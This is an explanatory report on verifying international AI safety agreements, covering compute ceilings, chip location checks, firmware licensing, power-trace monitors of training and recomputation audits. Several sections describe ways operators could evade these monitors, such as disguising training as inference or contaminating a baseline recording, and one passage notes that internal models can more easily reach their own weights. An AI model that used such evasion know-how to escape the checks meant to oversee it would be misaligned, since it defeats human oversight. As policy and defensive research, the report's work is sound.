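# Enforcing AI safety rules across borders: the technology, the institutions and competition with China

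## What does it take to make an AI safety rule bind across borders?

An AI guardrail is a safety rule that limits how people build, test, release or use an AI system. Governments write these rules for the companies and agencies under their own authority. But the most capable systems, which specialists call frontier AI, come from several countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a badly built or badly used system can cause harm far from where it was made. To prevent that harm, a guardrail has to apply wherever someone is able to break it, including in states that compete with the one that proposed it. People have suggested both technical remedies (ways to check what others do with AI) and institutional ones (bodies that would act on the results).

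Developers train an AI model by running a program that processes huge quantities of text or other data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot, is called inference. Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's H100. The processing power these chips supply is called compute.

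### What an outsider would have to see

Compliance with some AI safety rules is easier to check from outside than with others. Suppose two governments agree to cap the compute used to train any model at 10^25 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on a chip. To verify compliance, each would need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are, and that none had been used in a training run above the cap. The last of these is hard to establish. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of its longer report on verification, points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. An operator's assurance that a data center's chips only serve customers must therefore be checked separately.

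If a rule requires a test before release, a foreign government would have to verify that the test took place, that the result met the standard, and that the company released the same model it tested. A developer could submit a weaker model for the test. MIRI discusses addressing this by showing that the code and weights tested match those used in training or deployment. Even if they match, the test may be unreliable, because evaluators still cannot measure frontier capabilities well. A rule on release also does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warned that internal use may be more dangerous, since a model inside the company can more easily access private code and data, including its own weights.

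A limit on AI systems that do AI research unsupervised concerns this internal use. The work consists of inference and many experimental training runs on the company's own chips, and from outside it looks the same as the company's other work. An observer would need records of what the AI systems did, and proof that a person with the power to stop them had reviewed what they did. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy of a deployed model would be difficult, though perhaps feasible if the weights stay secure in a few data centres.

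Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and a day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). In the account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more loosely of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military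 AI* adds that they still have to decide which operations count as major. An autonomous weapon can look and behave from outside just like one under human direction, as Sastry and colleagues remark, so a foreign observer would need to see inside a rival's chain of command at the moment of an attack.

The compute ceiling leaves by far the largest physical trace of any of these guardrails, which partly explains why so many proposals begin with it.

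### From a rule to a response

Making an AI safety rule bind across borders takes four steps. The first is to put the rule in writing. The second is verification, which means finding out whether another party keeps the rule without relying on that party's word. Third, someone with the standing to do so has to judge that a party broke the rule. The fourth step is a response to the breach. Enforcement here means making a breach impossible, or giving it consequences serious enough to deter it.

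These steps can fail separately. Suppose analysts notice a new building that draws ten megawatts day and night, about the load of 10,000 H100s. The host state calls it a cryptocurrency mine, and mines of that size do exist. Verification has so far produced only a suspicion. Somebody must then decide whether to demand a visit, whether refusing one is a breach, and how sure they need to be. After that, a government must be willing to impose a penalty, such as cutting off chip supplies, at some cost to its own firms.

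Research has covered the steps very unevenly. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide an international agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms. They analyse only the mechanisms, and their analysis ends at detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of catching a violator and also leaves the response to future work. It does offer a useful standard for verification. A violation should be very likely to trigger a warning, and the warning should come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

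Inside one country, the state supplies all four steps through its legislature, inspectors, courts and penalties. But national law alone leaves gaps, some of them easy to exploit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* observes that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. American export controls ran into this problem because a Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent time on one elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps against such rentals in overseas data centres.

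Finished models cross borders even more easily, because the weights are a file. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone therefore cannot protect against the most severe risks. A regulator will struggle to find a stolen copy, since a single copy runs on relatively few chips, and the thief may be a criminal group or a hostile state with little fear of the law. The harm can also cross borders, as a pathogen designed with a model's help could spread far beyond the country where the model ran.

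The European Union, the United States and China have all adopted measures under which developers document and report on their own systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A foreign government has even less reason to rely on these reports than the government that receives them.

### Why most proposals work through compute

Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for using compute as the point of control by comparing it with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are very easy to copy and cannot be withdrawn once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and while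 one party uses a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

They draw four properties of compute from this. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills an industrial building and needs a lot of power and cooling. For example, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can deny a user access. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and knows the speed of each type. Its supply chain is also very concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute is essential to frontier AI. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years in the data that Sastry and colleagues cite.

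They also concede that training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. A narrow model for biology or military use can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed ceiling will allow stronger models each year. Compute governance suits large general-purpose systems best, and a treaty that relied on it would have to revise its limits.

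The supply chain starts with ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that computes. It also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the logic to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). None of these firms can expand quickly. ASML expects orders to exceed what it can deliver in both 2027 and 2028 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

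Inspectors could count AI hardware more easily at the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory stages of the supply chain than at the logic stage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took, by value, over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into phones, computers and other products, which an inspector would have to separate from AI hardware.

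Export controls have already tested the "withhold" part of the argument, with mixed results. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls nearly closed that market. The controls could not affect the stacks already in China.

How long the concentration will last is less certain. No EUV machine has gone to China since the Dutch government withdrew permission in 2019, according to *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*, an October 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. ASML's chief executive, who has an interest in continued sales there, says that China has a very long way to go, but a Chinese company has shown a prototype EUV light source. A second supply chain independent of these few firms would weaken any scheme that depends on counting their output.

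### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

A chip runs below its top speed because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that it achieves. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

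Anyone who wants to evade a ceiling can use fewer chips for longer or more chips for less time. The same run takes about 290 days with 1,000 chips and less than three with 100,000. The number of chips largely determines how quickly inspectors have to notice a run, so a yearly visit would be useless against the larger cluster. The ceiling itself matters just as much. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in nearly eight years.

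An outsider can learn the first two quantities in the formula from a count of chips by type. Even at an impossible 100 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need at least eleven and a half days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the count puts a firm upper limit on how much computation their owner could have done in a given period. To establish how much the owner actually did, a verifier needs evidence from the data centre about utilisation and time spent on training.

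### Keeping, catching and finding chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. They distinguish three tasks for inspectors and define success for each. The first is to keep declared chips within the rules, which succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement. The second is to bring new chips under control, which succeeds if any that could contribute to a violation end up in a monitored facility. The third is to find undeclared chips and data centres, which succeeds if no capacity above the threshold remains outside the regime.

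The tasks depend on one another. If control over new chips works, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips can reach a secret site. If the search fails, inspectors can monitor only the compute that a party has chosen to show them. For the other tasks, authorities have crude last resorts, such as cutting the power to a declared facility or halting production at the handful of plants that make new chips. The search has no such fallback, because authorities cannot shut down a site they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to break down first as dangerous models come to need less compute.

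### What rivalry adds

MIRI notes that a domestic regulator can often manage with lighter tools, since companies at home tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. A rival state can forge records, tamper with chips and turn inspectors away. A rule can collapse even if the rival does not cheat. Suppose the United States keeps to a ceiling on training and cannot see whether China does. The United States then bears the disadvantages of restraint for certain but benefits only if China also complies, and China is in the same position. Each has a reason to keep a secret reserve or to break the rule first, even if both would prefer that it held. A rule between rivals lasts only if each side can see the other keep it, so Wasil and colleagues think states may be much more willing to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

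An honest government needs a way to clear itself of suspicion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this as one purpose of verification, along with detecting and deterring violations. How verification would work between the United States and China is still largely unresolved. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the measures they describe are in place and do not model how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

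One obstacle is that each country would have to reveal information it would rather keep secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security. This trade-off is sharpest for basic facts, such as where data centres are and how much compute they hold, because a verifier needs them early on and they can reveal other strategic secrets.

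## Can a chip prove where it is, and be disabled if it is in the wrong place?

AI chips can help a verifier establish where they are. In location verification, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the chip's signed reply. Most supporters want it for American export controls, since officials want to know whether a chip sold to a firm in Malaysia has stayed there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that the same tools could later help monitor an international agreement on AI.

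### Timing a signed reply

The server generates a random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the chip. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. The server checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip and notes how long the exchange took. A valid signature identifies the chip, and nobody can have prepared the reply beforehand because the number was new. This signed reply is called an attestation, and advanced AI chips can already produce one.

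No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would still use 1,500 km, since some links are faster than fibre.

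Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer has declared that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 through fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules Shenzhen out. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Because an owner can add delay but cannot beat the speed of light, the test can show that a chip is near a server but never that it is far away. Grunewald makes the same point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, writing that officials can rule out that a chip is further away than it should be. The servers therefore have to be close to where the chips are supposed to be. Cable detours, busy routers and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make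 the test less precise, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit.

### How several servers narrow the area

The response time to one server places the chip within a disc on the map, and with several servers the chip must lie where all the discs overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tried this on a cloud machine, comparing the measured times with its true site and with 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The times were compatible with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones. Of the 169 measuring stations that responded, one reported a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that measurement by finding the area consistent with the most stations. The stations timed the connection to the machine, not a signed reply from the chip, so the experiment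 tested only the geometry.

A verifier can also estimate which location best explains all the delays, given past measurements from each server. This method, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), can locate a chip much more precisely than overlapping discs. In *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill of that name, the Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of delay-based methods at about 60 miles and considers that enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That may be right for honest owners, but the estimate assumes ordinary delays, so an owner can shift it by slowing the replies. With overlapping discs, slowing the replies only makes the discs larger, so they still contain the chip.

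Ordinary GPS signals can be forged, so they can't by themselves prove where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that satellite services that authenticate their signals, such as one offered by Europe's Galileo system, may be harder to forge.

### What a correct reply leaves open

A chip can be in a permitted location and still be used to break a rule. The timing test does not show what the chip computes, so it cannot reveal a training run above an agreed ceiling. It also does not identify the user. If a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip still passes because it has not moved.

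The server cannot locate a chip that does not respond. The chip may be in a crate, switched off, broken or in a smuggler's data centre, and the server cannot distinguish between these cases. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, because it works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network.

With a register of each chip's owner and site, the verifier would know which chips should respond, so a failure to respond would be more informative. The register would also produce false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop responding each year because of faults, and somebody would have to check on them.

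The method is secure only if the key stays secret, because anyone who copied it out of the chip could make another device answer in the chip's name. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) therefore proposes recognising a chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware. The verifier must also be able to trust the landmark servers and detect interference with the network between them and the chip. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined party can evade the method. To make evasion more expensive, they recommend a central register and a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion.

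The method could probably work sooner against smugglers than against states. Avellar and Grunewald, who are concerned with smugglers, include it among measures governments could implement in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers agreements between states, also rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years.

### Compared with inspections and declarations

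Export officials have other ways to find out where chips are. The ratings in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, and nobody has measured them in a trial.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, hidden ownership |
| Visiting the site | High | Invasive | Cost and labour, staged equipment |
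| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for the set-up only | Synthetic video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staging, synthetic video |
| Recalling random chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register and trained staff abroad |
| Timing a signed reply | High | Not invasive | No information until the chip is online |

A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such replicas can fool an inspector who only reads stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip produce a cryptographic attestation,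 which a non-working replica cannot do.

They also discuss recalling chips at random. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would list serial numbers, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. If 5 percent of a large buyer's chips are missing, a request for 60 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a counterfeit chip.

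Signal timing is cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the firmware, the software built into the chip, at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher server figure comes to $12.50 per chip a year. Their estimates come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has promoted the method. A chipmaker might well estimate higher costs.

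*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines what location checks can and cannot do for export enforcement (introduced on CSET's site by Tavenner, 2026, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*). According to Infobae, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, CSET came to a similar view of the relative costs, concluding in September 2026 that signal timing was the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review itself judged signal timing harder to evade than site inspections or sworn company statements. The low cost is plausible, because a server can repeat the test automatically while every visit takes up an inspector's time.

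BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so cost matters. Avellar and Grunewald would run the timing test continuously, use video for periodic checks, and reserve site visits for risky exports and chips whose replies look wrong.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the U.S. Senate as *S. 1705* (2025) in May 2025. Its sponsors said the technology it needed already existed, and there was some evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that engineers had demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100, and that two people told Reuters Alphabet uses something similar to track its Tensor chips across its data centres.

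The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025 and generally available since May 2026, does part of this job. Data-centre operators install the software on their servers to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that it also times messages to Nvidia's servers and can locate a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the software supports three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for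 Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions about chip tracking, Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", as reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, and he conceded that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

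Nvidia's later conduct fits his account. It first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it announced that certain neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States must also use the tool, so that they can show during Commerce Department audits which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. By comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

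This makes it hard to argue that locating a chip is infeasible when its operator cooperates. The association's word "untested" still partly applies when operators want to deceive. When Fleet Intelligence came out, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to work against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it. The new requirement removes that choice for some customers, but not for a smuggler's data centre. Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

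### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill would turn a supplier's condition into a legal duty. In the version that Avellar and Grunewald quote, the Secretary of Commerce must require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. That wording does not require signal timing. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft also allows facility inspections and company statements, though company statements would add little to existing self-reporting.

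The second duty is to report. An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee requires anyone with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is not at its authorised location. A version dated 28 June 2026, also on the committee's site, requires officials to assess which further mechanisms could detect diversion or illegal access, what they would cost, and which to recommend.

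The bill provides for locating chips but not for disabling them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the act as a requirement for mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and so leaves a manufacturer free to build one.

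The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, as the leaders of both chambers already had. Her sources said the text had changed little. She wrote that it would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported chips. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

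### From locating a chip to stopping it

If the timing test shows that a chip is in the wrong country, officials can investigate the seller and refuse further exports, but the chip keeps working. The new owner could block a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

Offline licensing avoids this by making the chip stop unless it receives permission to continue. James Petrie set out a minimal design in a 2024 paper on enforcing export controls through firmware. A regulator issues a licence, a small file signed with the regulator's secret key and valid for a certain amount of use on a particular chip. The owner can load the file onto the chip without an internet connection. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence.

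The regulator could renew a chip's licence only if the chip passes a location test, so a chip that did not respond would not be renewed. A licence to run an H100 at full speed for 30 days allows about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A smuggler who stole the chip on the first day would get at most that much computation from it. Licensing each chip does not by itself limit the size of a training run, because about 3,900 such licences together allow a run of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would also have to track who holds how many licences and what they use them for.

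Petrie thought that existing chips might support a firmware version within a year if they had certain security features, and that Nvidia's public documents suggested the H100 did. One of these features stops an owner from going back to older firmware that lacks the licence check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, in which case the scheme might need new chips. Petrie conceded that his version was vulnerable to physical attacks, but he expected them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

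A more robust version would build the licence check into the chip's circuits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes another design by Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each check the licence and can block essential functions. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or half a percent, so space is evidently not the obstacle. Ansari reports that no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms exist, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips in use would have them, a total of five and a half to eight years.

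In the meantime, modest protection may be worth having. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, recommends starting with tamper-evident chips, on which any attempt at manipulation leaves a permanent trace. These are enough where inspectors can examine the hardware from time to time. Ansari arrives at the same standard for treaties by analogy with nuclear inspections.

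In May 2025 Foster was planning to prevent chips from starting without the proper export licence. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

### The case against remote shut-off

Critics object that attackers could target any mechanism for disabling chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location tracking would endanger the systems that the chips run. The argument is stronger against licensing, because a thief with the regulator's signing key could license any number of smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down legitimate data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports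 that critics compare such measures to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that had built-in access for the US government and that few people wanted to buy.

Designers can reduce the second danger but not remove it. If licences last a year, an outage of a few days at the regulator would hardly affect a data centre, but a smuggler could use a stolen chip for up to a year. A one-week licence limits the smuggler much more, but it makes every honest operator depend on prompt renewal.

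Foreign customers may not want a chip that Washington can disable. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether embedded controls would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors and kill switches, and it said when it presented Fleet Intelligence that its chips have no remote shut-off, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, but customers' fear is reasonable, because a government that can withhold a licence over a safety violation can also withhold it in a trade dispute. Petrie saw a possible benefit for manufacturers, who might be allowed to sell licensed chips to customers now barred from buying any.

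An American licensing law would apply only to chips under American jurisdiction. For the scheme to enforce a rule on both the United States and China, Huawei would have to build the same function into its Ascend chips, and the two governments would have to agree on who signs the licences.

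## Can a data centre prove what its chips are computing?

Besides a chip's location, a verifier needs evidence of what the chip computes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by a hardware firm that builds such checks, gives three examples of claims that a developer might have to prove:

- These chips only run models and do not train them.
- The model they run is the one that passed its tests.
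- This training run follows the declared code and data.

The developer will want to prove what its chips are computing without revealing model weights or customers' data. That rules out the simplest method, which is to let an inspector read everything.

### Running a model or training one

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass the model makes predictions, in the backward pass the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and in the optimiser update it changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The chip draws a different amount of current in each phase. A verifier can measure this with a probe around the power cable, without relying on software the operator controls.

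Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open-weight language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, and built a classifier to sort them into training, inference and other work. On models that were not used to build it, the classifier was right 97 percent of the time. The clearest mark of training was the optimiser update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory and so causes a brief dip in the current.

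An operator hiding its training would disguise it, so Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of making training look like inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, which mixes small updates to a few added weights into long stretches of real inference. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, and a different disguise might defeat it.

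Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach of recording only permitted work and flagging whatever looks different. On one H200 running a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows containing training, with the training disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would together raise over 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a rate estimated from a single alarm is very uncertain.

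Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted workload, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, contaminating about 5 percent of the recording used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one of the concealed runs completely. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine while they record.

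Putting a probe on every chip would also take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to detect training from the power use of a whole facility. In a large run, the chips all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. With a meter that takes two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute observations, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise tested, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same performance. However, all the power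 data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

A treaty could try to make training impractical, rather than detect it, by limiting the traffic between chips, since large training runs need far more of it than inference does. Ansari describes a proposal to keep traffic leaving an authorised group of chips below 1 GB a second. Suppose two such groups each train a copy of a model with 100 billion weights and exchange an update of two bytes per weight. Sending the 200 GB update over a 1 GB/s link would take at least 200 seconds, while computing it may take about one second.

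Newer training methods weaken this barrier because they exchange updates much less often. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare nevertheless include such limits.

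A verifier could also require the operator to wipe the chips' memory periodically. Amodo lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting tools. In the usual design, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, and the chip must quickly return a hash of it, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. To answer correctly, the chip has to hold all the random data, which leaves no room for anything else. A hidden training run would lose its progress at every wipe unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere, so the verifier would also have to watch the storage and the network.

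### Serving the model that passed its tests

The verifier can rule out a switch of models after the test by keeping a hash of the tested weights and having the chips that serve the model attest to the hash of the weights they have loaded. Nvidia's H100 has some of the features this requires, including secret keys fused into the chip at manufacture and a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware. But Ansari concludes that attestation secure enough for a treaty still needs research. One reason is that the H100's protected mode did not work across several chips, according to a report from April 2025. Nvidia had suggested by then that its next generation would support this.

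Recomputation checks a chip's work without relying on the chip's own report. The operator stores every input and output, and a device on the network cables records a hash of everything that passes. Later the verifier picks some records at random. The operator has to produce the originals, which must match the hashes, and a trusted machine reruns the inputs on the tested model to check whether it gets the same outputs.

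Neither government would accept a network tap, the device on the cables, if its processor were built by the other. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that avoids this problem. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the operator can check that only hashes reach the verifier. The device also evens out timing and overwrites spare fields in the traffic, where an operator could hide messages.

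They have not built the tap, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The tap is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of hidden work out of the data centre through the cables. It would not prevent the work itself, and somebody would still have to guard the doors to stop people from carrying the results out.

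The verifier can learn a lot from rerunning a small sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier rechecks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Smaller fractions need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting them.

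The smallest fraction that matters depends on the size of the data centre. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, 1 percent of the capacity is 100 chips, which would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. In a cluster of a million, 1 percent is 10,000 chips, which would need 29 days. Inspectors should therefore choose n according to the smallest amount of computation they need to detect. The formula also applies only to work the operator recorded, because unrecorded work cannot be sampled. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the records account for all of the chips' time.

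Recomputation is also difficult because two honest runs of the same model on the same input can give different answers. Chips round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through one model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the model's top-ranked word.

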